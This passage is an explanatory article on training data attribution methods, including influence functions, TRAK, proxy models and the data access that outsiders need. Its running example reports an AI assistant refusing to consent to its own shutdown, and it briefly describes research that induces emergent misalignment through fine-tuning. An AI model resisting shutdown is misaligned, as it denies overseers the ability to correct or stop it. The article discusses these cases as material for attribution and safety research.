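# Training data attribution and dataset disclosure: why tracing a model's outputs to its training examples requires access to those examples

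## What training data attribution is, and the argument for assuming access to the data

Training data attribution is the task of estimating how much each example in a model's training set contributed to a given output. It applies to any model trained on data, including image classifiers and music generators, but much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

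A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, billions of them in large models. During training, an algorithm runs example texts through the model, measures how poorly the model predicted each one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The full collection of examples is called the training set. After training, the model runs on its weights alone, and because every example influenced the same weights, nothing in the model links a particular weight to a particular text.

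Training usually comes in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous volume of general text, much of it from the web, and gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues training on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set, such as sample dialogues, so that the model behaves like an assistant or handles a specialised job. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo models. For one of them, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion documents, or about 4.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Only 1.6 billion of those tokens, roughly one in 2,900, were used in the stages after pretraining that turn the model into an assistant.

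### One refusal and the texts behind it

In 2023, a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed "living and learning" and would like to continue.

The model might have copied a reply like that from a passage about a reluctant machine, or it might have absorbed a broader theme from thousands of texts. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training passages that most increased the likelihood of the refusal. For their largest model, with 52 billion weights, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. The next passage described a man dying of thirst in a desert, face to face with a snake, and a third described chronic illness as a quarrel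 among the parts of a body. These passages share hardly any wording with the refusal, but they share its theme of wanting to carry on.

A model with 810 million weights gave quite different results. Its top passages had little in common with the refusal except shared words. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing" under their own authority, and another was about a government with "no right to continue existing". Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language account of the same work, interprets the difference as a sign that larger models generalise at a more abstract level.

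In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) frame what "contributed" means as a counterfactual question: how would the model's behaviour change if one or more examples were removed from the training set, or added to it? The leave-one-out effect of the Hal scene is how much less likely the refusal becomes when the model is retrained without that scene. Retraining a 52-billion-weight model once for every passage would be too expensive, so Grosse and colleagues used an influence function, a formula that approximates the effect without retraining.

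The method still needs a candidate set, the examples among which it divides responsibility for an output. Ideally, this is the entire training set. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they thought they had probably missed passages more influential than the ones they found. They also ran their calculations on pretrained models, but the assistant that gave the refusal had been fine-tuned too. Their ranking therefore excludes anything the assistant learned about shutdown from the fine-tuning dialogues.

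Anthropic reports that a small fraction of the training data accounts for most of the influence on a typical output, but that any one passage has very little influence, much less than the information in an ordinary sentence. So although the Hal passage ranks first, it is one of many passages that each contributed slightly, not the single source of the output.

### Attribution and citation

Many chatbots now attach links to their answers. This is often called attribution too, but it works differently from training data attribution. The system searches the web or a database and adds the pages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training data, which determine the model's weights, from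 retrieved text, which is context the model receives at the moment of use. The links therefore identify pages the system fetched for that answer and give no information about what shaped the weights during training.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, criticise the use of "attribution" for both things and name them separately. A corroborative source supports an output, and a contributive source is a training example that helped to produce it. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page can corroborate that figure whether or not the model trained on the page. The Hal scene contributed to the refusal but doesn't corroborate it, because no document could show that a program enjoys living.

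Text matching falls between the two. OLMoTrace takes a response from an OLMo model and, in about four and a half seconds, finds the stretches of it that occur word for word in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn users against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that supports it. Influential passages may also not match the output's wording. In the shutdown example, the 52-billion-weight model's top passages shared so little wording with the refusal that a search for exact matches would probably have missed them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying how models work, classes matching and influence estimates as complementary branches of attribution. Only influence estimates address the counterfactual question, but both methods work by going through the training set.

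### Who wants it, and for what

Attribution is most immediately useful to developers. A company whose model produces false or toxic answers would like to know which training data to remove. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, selecting training data and valuing data as the main applications, and its software runs several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion weights using four graphics processors. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on selecting data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler techniques were sometimes a reasonable substitute.

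Safety researchers use attribution to study how unwanted behaviour gets into a model. One puzzle is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad material, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it scored about 1% on a test of "evil" replies. When they trained on only the examples that attribution had ranked as most influential, the score rose to around 10%. Because they retrained the model, this is better evidence than a plausible-looking ranking, but it isn't an explanation. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also reports raising and lowering misalignment by this kind of filtering, but it gives no convincing account of what the influential examples have in common, and the extreme examples differed from model to model.

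Writers, artists and other creators have money and reputation at stake. Cheng and colleagues sketch a royalty system modelled on Spotify's, in which creators receive small payments in proportion to their influence on a model's outputs. Wührl and colleagues add that some payments may not require fine-grained attribution, because a blanket licence can pay a whole class of creators without tracing anything. Credit is harder to give in bulk, because writers cannot become known as experts through answers that never mention them.

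Cheng and colleagues suggest that governments could let qualified outside auditors run attribution queries on a model, so that they need not examine the whole dataset. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also envisages tracing a safety failure to specific content in the pretraining or fine-tuning data, but notes that most methods scale badly and often miss relevant examples. In the shutdown case, an auditor might want to know whether the refusal came from old science fiction or from dialogues the developer wrote, because the two causes would call for quite different remedies.

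### The developer and the outside attributor

A model's developer holds the training set, the weights and the settings of the training run, so it can trace outputs to training data privately and without anyone's permission. An outsider who wants to do the same, such as a novelist, an academic or an auditor without special powers, lacks that access.

Outsiders can usually send a model questions and read its answers, either through a website or through an API, an interface for other programs. They can also download the weights of some models, but developers may release weights without data. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had published the weights of Llama 3 without its training data or a list of sources. In 2026, Wührl and colleagues described non-disclosure of training data as the current practice of commercial services. OLMo is an exception, so members of the public can trace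 its responses through its complete training set. Liu and colleagues say that the tracing tool, OLMoTrace, would work for any language model, provided that whoever runs the service has all of the model's training data.

### The argument for assuming access

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, take up the outside attributor's position and ask what can be done when the model is closed. They consider several degrees of closure, down to an outsider who cannot even send the model a question. Their main remedy is a proxy model, a stand-in that the outsider trains on the same data as the original and then examines in its place. In every case they assume that the outsider has the full training set. Their introduction gives three reasons, here set out as premises:

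1. Attribution requires knowledge of the candidate data.
2. Developers often disclose training sets, for transparency or to comply with the law.
3. Many services let users fine-tune a model on data that the users supply.

The conclusion is that a study of attribution from outside may treat the model as hidden and the data as known.

Later in the paper, Zhang and colleagues justify the first two premises more fully but add nothing to the point about fine-tuning. They argue that without the data, the task as they define it breaks down, because it consists of scoring individual training examples. Someone without the data would more commonly use membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set, but they treat that as outside the scope of their work. They cite the European Union's AI Act and two American bills as signs of where disclosure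 law is heading. They concede in their limitations that full access "is still not the case for many generative AI models".

The assumption of access to the training data can mean two things. It may only set the scope of an experiment, in which case it needs little defence, since anyone may study the situation where the data are available. Or it may be a claim that outsiders actually have this access. That stronger claim needs much more defence, and the appeals to disclosure and to fine-tuning services only make sense as support for it.

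The premise about candidate data holds only if attribution requires the training examples themselves, not just some weaker form of access. For example, an outsider might have a description of the data by source and type, or a way to check whether a particular document is in the set. A novelist might have only the novels whose influence is in question, out of a training set of several trillion tokens. If none of these is enough, then outside attributors need the data, but whether they have it is a question for the other two premises.

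The premise about disclosure holds only if developers give outside attributors the actual training examples, from every stage of training that could have shaped the output. A statement that a model was trained on "books" does not give anyone the Hal scene to score, and a report filed with a government office might never be released. Disclosure also has to happen often for the models whose outputs people want to trace. A high rate of disclosure among research models would do little for a novelist with a question about a commercial chatbot.

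The premise about fine-tuning easily meets the requirement for data access, because a customer who uploads a thousand examples to a fine-tuning interface, a service that trains the provider's model further on the customer's own data, already has those examples. Cheng and colleagues point out that attribution also takes far less computation on a set this much smaller, perhaps little enough to retrain the model and measure the effects directly. But the uploaded examples have to be the right candidates for explaining the output. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its letters to customers, and the model then refuses to consent to its own shutdown. The letters may have had nothing to do with the refusal. The premise therefore holds only if there is some way to separate the effects of the bank's data from those of pretraining, and if the bank can compute or measure the attribution scores even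 though the provider usually keeps the weights.

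## Why attribution needs the candidate examples

The argument for assuming access starts from the premise that attribution requires knowledge of the candidate data. Zhang and colleagues build this premise into their definition, in which an attribution method takes a test point z (the output someone wants to explain), a training set S of n examples, x₁ to xₙ, and the trained model f. It returns n scores, written τ(z, S; f), one for each example. Without S, there are no examples to score and no way to tell how many scores there should be.

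A definition alone can't settle much, because someone could propose another that leaves S out. More importantly, the model alone doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, as an example with a few small numbers can prove.

### Two training sets, one model

A program might read three numbers during training and output their mean from then on. After training on 1, 3 and 8, it outputs 4. After training on 3, 4 and 5, it also outputs 4. The two trained programs are identical, but retraining without the largest number would change the output to 2 in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

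| Training set | Example removed | New output | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 8 | 1 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| 1, 3, 8 | 3 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 1, 3, 8 | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Removing the largest example shifts the output by −2 in one case and by −0.5 in the other. Someone who has only the program gets 4 from every query, and any of the infinitely many sets of three numbers with a mean of 4 could have produced that program.

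A language model stores billions of numbers instead of one, so it reveals much more about its training data than this program does. Membership inference depends on that, but whoever uses it must also start with a candidate text. The example with the means proves only that a model need not determine its own attribution scores. Researchers have to measure how much a particular large model reveals.

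### Leave-one-out retraining and the influence function

The table shows leave-one-out retraining, the most direct way to compute the scores. This method trains the model on all n examples and measures its loss on z, a number for how poorly the model predicts z. It then deletes x₁, retrains the model with the same settings, and measures the loss on z again. The difference between the two losses is the score of x₁. The method then puts x₁ back and does the same for x₂ and each remaining example, which takes n retrainings in all.

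Each leave-one-out run trains on the other n − 1 examples. So a novelist who wants the leave-one-out effect of only one novel still needs the whole training set to retrain the model.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics into modern machine learning. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over all the examples. Instead of deleting an example x, they give it slightly more weight in that average and work out how fast the best weights move in response. The calculation has three ingredients:

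- The gradient of the loss on z. This is a list with one entry per weight, each entry showing how the loss on z would change if that weight changed.
- The gradient of the loss on x, which shows how training on x pushes the weights.
- The Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place.

Giving x more weight changes the loss on z at a rate of

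−∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

where ∇L is a gradient and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Removing x amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so multiplying the formula by −1/n gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect without any retraining.

We can check the formula on the program that outputs a mean. Suppose its only weight, θ, is also its output, and its loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The θ that minimises the average loss is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 8 is θ − x = −4, and the Hessian is 1. Giving 8 more weight therefore raises the output at a rate of 4, and removing it should shift the output by −4/3, or about −1.33. The true shift was −2. The two differ because the formula divides by n while the exact answer divides by n − 1, a large difference for three examples but a negligible one for a thousand.

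In this example the Hessian is 1 whatever the data. In a real model, it is an average over all n training examples, so the data enter the calculation twice. The example x supplies its own gradient, and the entire set supplies H. An incomplete set damages these two parts to very different degrees. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, and for the 500 most influential images the formula's predictions closely matched the results of retraining. When they estimated the Hessian's part of the calculation from just 5,000 random draws, the results were noisier, but they could still identify the most influential images.

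So an attributor can estimate H from a sample of the training set. But computing the gradient of x requires running x itself through the model, so neither a sample of other examples nor a description of x is enough. A summary disclosure that lists "books", for example, doesn't provide the text needed to compute a gradient.

### TracIn and TRAK

Instead of the Hessian, TracIn uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A training step on x moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on x. If the gradient of z points the same way as the gradient of x, that step also lowers the loss on z. TracIn measures this agreement with the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn as computing this dot product at several checkpoints,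 multiplying each one by the learning rate (the size of the training steps at that point), and adding up the results. The calculation requires x, z and the checkpoints, and other training examples affect it only through the saved weights.

TRAK goes back to a single formula and makes it affordable for big models. A gradient with billions of entries is too long to store for every example, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix that compresses it to a few thousand entries or so while roughly preserving dot products. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, write the score for this family of methods as

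g(z)ᵀ (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ g(x)

Here g is a compressed gradient, and G is a matrix with one row for each of the N training examples. GᵀG replaces the Hessian, and the small term λI keeps the inverse stable. Every training example is used twice, as a row of G and as the g(x) that receives a score.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model a little on the output itself, once to make it more likely and once to make it less likely, and see which training examples the model then predicts better or worse. The method starts from the output, but it needs the training examples as much as the other methods do, because its last step measures the model's loss on them.

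None of this guarantees that the scores are accurate. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and compared the predictions of four methods with the results of 400 retrained models. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked the retrained models perfectly. EK-FAC, the version of the influence function that Grosse and colleagues used on the shutdown refusal, reached a correlation of 0.26. TrackStar, a relative of TRAK built for very large datasets, reached 0.18. SOURCE, which follows the training run in a few coarse segments, reached 0.39, and MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of training, reached 0.98.

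These results come from fine-tuning a small model and may differ in other settings. Still, MAGIC, the most accurate method, also had the greatest requirements, since it reruns all of training on the full dataset and saves intermediate states. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE on open models such as Llama and Qwen only for their own fine-tuning runs, because these models come with only their final weights.

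### Scoring a text the model never saw

Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can write a sentence, compute its gradient, and use the sentence in place of x in the influence formula. The formula returns a score whether or not the sentence was in the training set, so the score can't show that the model was trained on it.

Grosse and colleagues deliberately tested sentences that the model had not trained on. They invented a country, the Republic of Astrobia, with a first president called Zorald Pfaff, and measured how strongly made-up sentences would push the model to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with that name. Sentences that mentioned the office before the name scored consistently high, even when reworded. Sentences with the name first scored much lower, and removing the description of the office didn't change their scores. Their influence came from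 the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from any fact about Astrobia.

The scores were valid answers to a different question. Grosse and colleagues define influence as the effect of adding a text to the training set, which corresponds to a weight of +1/n. Removing a text corresponds to −1/n. Because the formula is a linear approximation, it gives the two changes effects of equal size and opposite sign. The calculation is the same whether or not the text is already in the training set. If it is, the formula describes adding a second copy.

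In the example of the means, the trained program outputs 4, and the formula predicts that adding 8 to its training data would raise the output by about 1.33. The true rise is 1, whether the program was trained on 1, 3 and 8 or on 3, 4 and 5, since the new mean is 5 either way. The score is about equally good as a forecast in both cases. But it can't show whether 8 helped to produce the output, because it is the same for both programs and only the first was trained on 8.

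Developers often want to forecast how data will affect a model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) scores documents by the gradient they would induce in a reference model, to trace how training data degrade a model's safety. Scoring text a model hasn't seen makes sense when choosing what it should train on next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes this choice from attribution, warning that the examples that most influenced a model need not be the right ones to train it on next.

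A text the model has never seen may score higher than one that taught it something. Koh and Liang observed that in a simple classifier, examples with high training loss get more influence. A model also tends to have higher loss on unfamiliar text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that for the most common facts, fewer of the top-ranked passages stated the fact or mentioned the names in it. They suspect this is partly because the model learned these facts early, so by the end of training the passages that taught them produced only small gradients.

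Large language models pose a further problem, even when the text was in the training set. The influence formula assumes that training ends at a single best set of weights, but theirs does not. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores more modestly, as the effect of nudging the finished model towards a text while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. This is quite different from how the model would have turned out if it had never been trained on the text. Retraining was also impractical for Chang and colleagues, so they too tested the effect of adding text: they gave the finished model one extra training step on each top-ranked passage and measured how much more likely the output became.

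An outsider with open weights can thus find texts that would push a model towards a given output, but needs separate evidence that a text was in the training set to say that it contributed.

### What a partial candidate set does

An outsider who has some of the training examples, and knows they are genuine, can still miss the real source of an output, because some example always ranks first even when the source is missing. In the program trained on 1, 3 and 8, an outsider who has only 1 and 3 will correctly find that both pull the output down. But the outsider has no candidate for what pulled the output up to 4, and the scores don't show that a candidate is missing.

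Small candidate sets can also make a method look better than it is. Earlier work had tested TRAK on tracing facts to sentences, using about 300 wrong sentences alongside the correct ones for each fact. When Chang and colleagues reproduced that test, TRAK scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first. When they ran it on all 19.6 million sentences in the collection, the score fell to 0.001. They attribute the low score mostly to the kind of gradient TRAK uses and its failure to correct for passages with unusually large gradients. These weaknesses had much less effect on the score when there were only about 300 wrong sentences to rule out.

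Missing examples don't necessarily make the scores of the remaining ones wrong. Given the model's weights and a decent estimate of the Hessian, a novel's influence score is the same whether or not anyone scores the other books. But without the other books' scores, the novelist can't work out the novel's rank or its share of the total influence, which are the figures that matter for a royalty.

Near-duplicates cause another problem. Suppose a program outputs the largest number it has trained on, and its training data is 3, 8 and 8. Removing either 8 leaves the output at 8, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both lowers the output to 3. Someone who had only one of the copies would conclude that it made no difference. With the complete list, they could see that there are two and remove them together.

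The complete list makes that remedy possible, but attribution methods don't apply it automatically. Quirke and colleagues explain that the methods in their library assume the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each member, which here would be zero plus zero. Shapley values, from game theory, deal with groups properly by considering every possible subset of the data, but computing them exactly takes 2ⁿ training runs for n examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy and distractors both lower attribution performance, based on experiments that change one property of a training corpus at a time.

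Famous quotations may show, in a large model, that each copy of a text matters little when there are many copies. Grosse and colleagues asked which texts most influenced their 52-billion-weight model to continue "Happy families are all alike" with the rest of Tolstoy's sentence. The top 100 all contained nearly the same passage, and the highest influence was only 0.009, meaning that one more copy would make the continuation about 0.9% more likely. The top text for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, though that speech must be all over the web too. The comparison doesn't settle whether duplication explains Tolstoy's low score, because the Gettysburg continuation was longer, which leaves more room for a text to raise its probability.

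### How researchers have narrowed the search

Searching the training examples is expensive even for developers who have all of them. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues estimated that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining itself, then millions of dollars, and that a simple implementation would have to repeat the computation for every output. They tried two ways to reduce this cost.

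In one method, Grosse and colleagues ranked the training texts for each output by how many words they shared with it, counting rare words more heavily, and computed influence only for the top 10,000. This filter takes little compute, but it assumes that influential texts share vocabulary with the output. The researchers warn that it significantly biases the results and hides the more abstract connections, which were among the most interesting they found.

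The other method was to search an unfiltered sample and share the computation across many outputs. A training text's gradient is the same for every output being studied, so they computed it once and compared it with the gradients of many outputs. They compressed the output gradients to fit them in memory. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. The Hal scene and the man in the desert came from this unfiltered search, while the passage about chronic illness was the best result from the filtered one.

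They based the figure of 10 million on a smaller scan. They fitted a curve to its highest scores and calculated that, for most outputs, about 5 million random sequences would contain as many highly influential texts as the word filter had found. The curve also shows that very high scores are rare but can be far above the rest, so a scan that misses part of the corpus may miss the most influential texts. For several outputs of their 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence.

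The people who did this sampling had the corpus. A random sample supports conclusions about the rest of the training data only if someone draws it from that data. An outsider who collects web pages that seem likely to be in the corpus does not have a random sample.

A year later, Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided sampling. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on English C4, a public collection of web text, and used TrackStar to score all 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens, for more than 5,000 factual statements. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of the ten highest-scoring passages stated it.

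Keyword search was better at finding such passages, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. An extra training step on one of TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for a passage found by keyword search. Some of TrackStar's choices were plainly wrong. When the model correctly answered that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the passage TrackStar ranked first out of 365 million was a notice for a podcast about games and comics. A complete candidate set ensures that the right texts are available, but an attribution method may still fail to find them.

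More recent work has mostly used bigger models and smaller datasets. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran influence functions on Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights, and scored 3.8 million examples from its fine-tuning. They say that, to their knowledge, no one had previously built a reusable index at that scale, meaning one that can be used for new queries without recomputing the training gradients. They compress the stored gradients heavily because reading them takes up most of the time. In a smaller test with 233,000 examples, an earlier method took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients, while theirs took 7 seconds. The dattri-LLM software can handle even larger models.

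Scoring every pretraining document of a big commercial model would be a much larger task. The 160 billion tokens in Chang and colleagues' experiment are about 3.5% of the 4.6 trillion used to train OLMo. Liu and colleagues' OLMoTrace tool searches all 4.6 trillion, but they chose word-for-word matching because they considered influence functions intractable at that size.

Researchers also don't yet know how far to trust the rankings. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test on pretraining data, found that highly ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. These findings are reasons to treat a ranking as a hypothesis and test it by retraining, which also requires the training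 data.

### Who has to hold the examples

The premise that attribution requires knowledge of the candidate data could mean that somebody must hold the examples, that the outside attributor must, or that the public must. The mathematics supports only the first. Computing a score for x requires the text of x and a model to run it through, but the person who computes the score need not be the person who wants it.

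In Anthropic's work on the shutdown refusal, researchers searched the company's own pretraining text and published the passages that ranked highest, so anyone can read the results without having the corpus. OLMoTrace likewise requires the service provider, but not its users, to have the training data.

IBM's *Untraceable attribution risk for AI*, an entry in its catalogue of AI risks, states that without access to the content of the training data, source attribution "can be severely limited or impossible", and that this makes it hard for users, validators and auditors to understand and trust a model. The claim about attribution is right if nobody has access to the data. If the developer has access but the auditor doesn't, attribution is still possible, but the auditor depends on the developer to do it.

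Zhang and colleagues take a similar step when they move from their definition to the assumption that outsiders have the full training set. The assumption follows only if no one who has the data will run the calculation for outsiders. This extra premise is often reasonable, since a developer might well refuse, or might offer results that outsiders can't check. But it is a claim about how companies behave, and it doesn't come from the definition of attribution.

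The case for giving outsiders the data is strongest when they have reason to distrust the developer's answer, because checking a ranking independently requires the same examples that went into it. A single auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement. The data need to be published only if anyone should be able to trace an output and check the result.

How much data an outsider needs also depends on the question. A novelist with open weights, a copy of the novel and reliable confirmation that it was in the training set could estimate the book's influence on an output without seeing anyone else's work. The estimate would have all the inaccuracies of the formula, and calculating it would require some stand-in text for the Hessian. But Zhang and colleagues consider a more demanding case, in which people who supplied data want to be paid according to how their contributions rank within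 the full training set, which depends on everyone else's examples. If the developer keeps the weights private, the novelist can't compute the gradient of the novel unless a proxy model can replace the original.

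## Attribution with the training data but without the model

An outsider who has the training data but not the target model's weights can compute gradients on a proxy model instead. The proxy's weights will never exactly match the target's, so its attribution scores are useful only if roughly the same examples matter to both models. Zhang and colleagues tested when this holds.

### Five kinds of restricted access

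Zhang and colleagues describe five situations in which an outsider has the complete training set but not the trained model. They distinguish a model's architecture family, such as Transformer or ResNet, from its detailed settings, such as the number and width of its layers.

| What the outsider has besides the data | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture family and answers to queries | GPT-3 | Guess the settings, train a proxy, and make it imitate the target |
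| Architecture family only | A model described in a blog post but not released | Guess the settings and train a proxy |
| Answers to queries only | Suno, a commercial music generator | Guess the architecture too, train a proxy, and make it imitate the target |
| Nothing | A financial firm's internal risk model | Guess the architecture and train a proxy |
| Architecture and all settings, but too little computing power for training | A large model before its training run | Compute scores on an untrained model, or on the public model that the target starts from |

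In knowledge distillation, a proxy learns to imitate the target from both the training data and the probabilities the target assigns to possible answers. The version Zhang and colleagues used needs an interface that returns those probabilities, not just finished text. They warned that two models can give nearly the same answers but have quite different gradients.

### The linear datamodeling score

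The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For a given output, it works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, each typically containing half the examples.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record the new output.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The total is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

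An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order had no relation to the right one. Researchers usually average the score over many outputs.

The program that outputs a mean can serve as an example again. Suppose it trains on 1, 3, 4 and 8, so its output is 4. A sensible method might score each number by its distance from the mean: −3, −1, 0 and +4. A faulty method might mix up the scores of 1 and 3. There are six ways to keep half the data:

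| Numbers kept | Actual output | Sensible prediction | Faulty prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| 1, 4 | 2.5 | −3 | −1 |
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | −1 | −3 |
| 1, 8 | 4.5 | +1 | +3 |
| 3, 8 | 5.5 | +3 | +1 |
| 4, 8 | 6 | +4 | +4 |

The sensible predictions rank the subsets in the same order as the actual outputs, so their LDS is 1. The faulty predictions rank four of the six subsets one place too high or too low. The formula for rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/m(m² − 1), where d is the error in each subset's rank and m is the number of subsets. Here it gives 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Mixing up two of the four scores lowers the LDS surprisingly little, because the number 8 has the largest effect and both methods score it correctly.

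To test a proxy, Zhang and colleagues took the predictions from the proxy's scores and the actual outputs from retrained copies of the target.

### How well the proxies worked

The experiments had three target models. The first was ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on 5,000 pictures to distinguish cats from dogs. The second was a Music Transformer trained on 5,000 examples to generate piano music. The third was GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each target, Zhang and colleagues used 50 random halves of the training data and a model retrained on each, all taken from *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution. They computed all the proxies' scores with TRAK.

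| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Identical architecture | 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-9 | Same design, deeper | 2.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-9 | Same design, narrower | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
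| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Identical architecture | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | Identical architecture | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

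Each proxy should be compared with a model of the same architecture as the target, which shows what TRAK can achieve when the outsider guesses every setting correctly. Some proxies did very well by that standard. A ResNet with a quarter of the target's weights kept almost 90% of the same-architecture score, and one with 1.5% of the weights kept about two-thirds.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a similar architecture matters more than a similar size, and that an outsider who knows the architecture family can guess the rest without much loss. The image results support the point about size. The deeper ResNet-9 is almost the same size as ResNet-18 but scored nearly three times as high.

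The claim about guessing is weaker. ResNet-18 is also a ResNet, yet it scored lower than a plain convolutional network about a fortieth of its size. In the music experiment, halving the number of layers barely changed the score, but adding three layers lowered it by more than a third. Someone who knew only that the target was a ResNet or a Music Transformer could easily have picked one of the bad proxies.

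The close result for DistilGPT2 may not carry over to closed commercial models, because DistilGPT2 is a compressed copy of GPT-2 and outsiders are unlikely to have such a copy of a closed model. When the stand-in was TinyStories-GPT2-3M, a far smaller model trained on simple stories, the score fell by more than a third.

Training the proxies to imitate the target did not clearly improve attribution. Across all 15 proxies that Zhang and colleagues could run, it raised the attribution scores of eight, lowered those of six and left one unchanged. Most of the changes were tiny, even though the training did bring the proxies' answers closer to the target's. Permission to query a closed model therefore seems to add little to attribution. An outsider gains much more from knowing how the developer built the model.

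### Scores from a model that has not seen the data

To test attribution when training is too expensive, Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores on the publicly available GPT-2, without fine-tuning it on the WikiText-2 passages. These scores had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. Scores from the fine-tuned model had an LDS of 0.169 in the proxy comparison, so the small advantage of the original GPT-2 probably means little.

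They also used each set of scores to choose training data, fine-tuning a fresh GPT-2 on the top-ranked 60% of the passages and measuring its loss on held-out text. Both selections gave lower loss than a random selection, by about the same margin. Even image classifiers with random weights gave TRAK scores that predicted the results of retraining better than chance, although these were small networks on simple tasks.

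This makes sense because every retrained GPT-2 in the test started from the same downloadable model, so gradients at that starting point indicate how training on each passage will change the model. The influence formula can score a text a model has never seen in the same way. Using these early gradients could save an outsider a lot of computing. But a respectable LDS therefore isn't evidence that the scores reflect anything particular to the finished model.

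### Small proxies for large models

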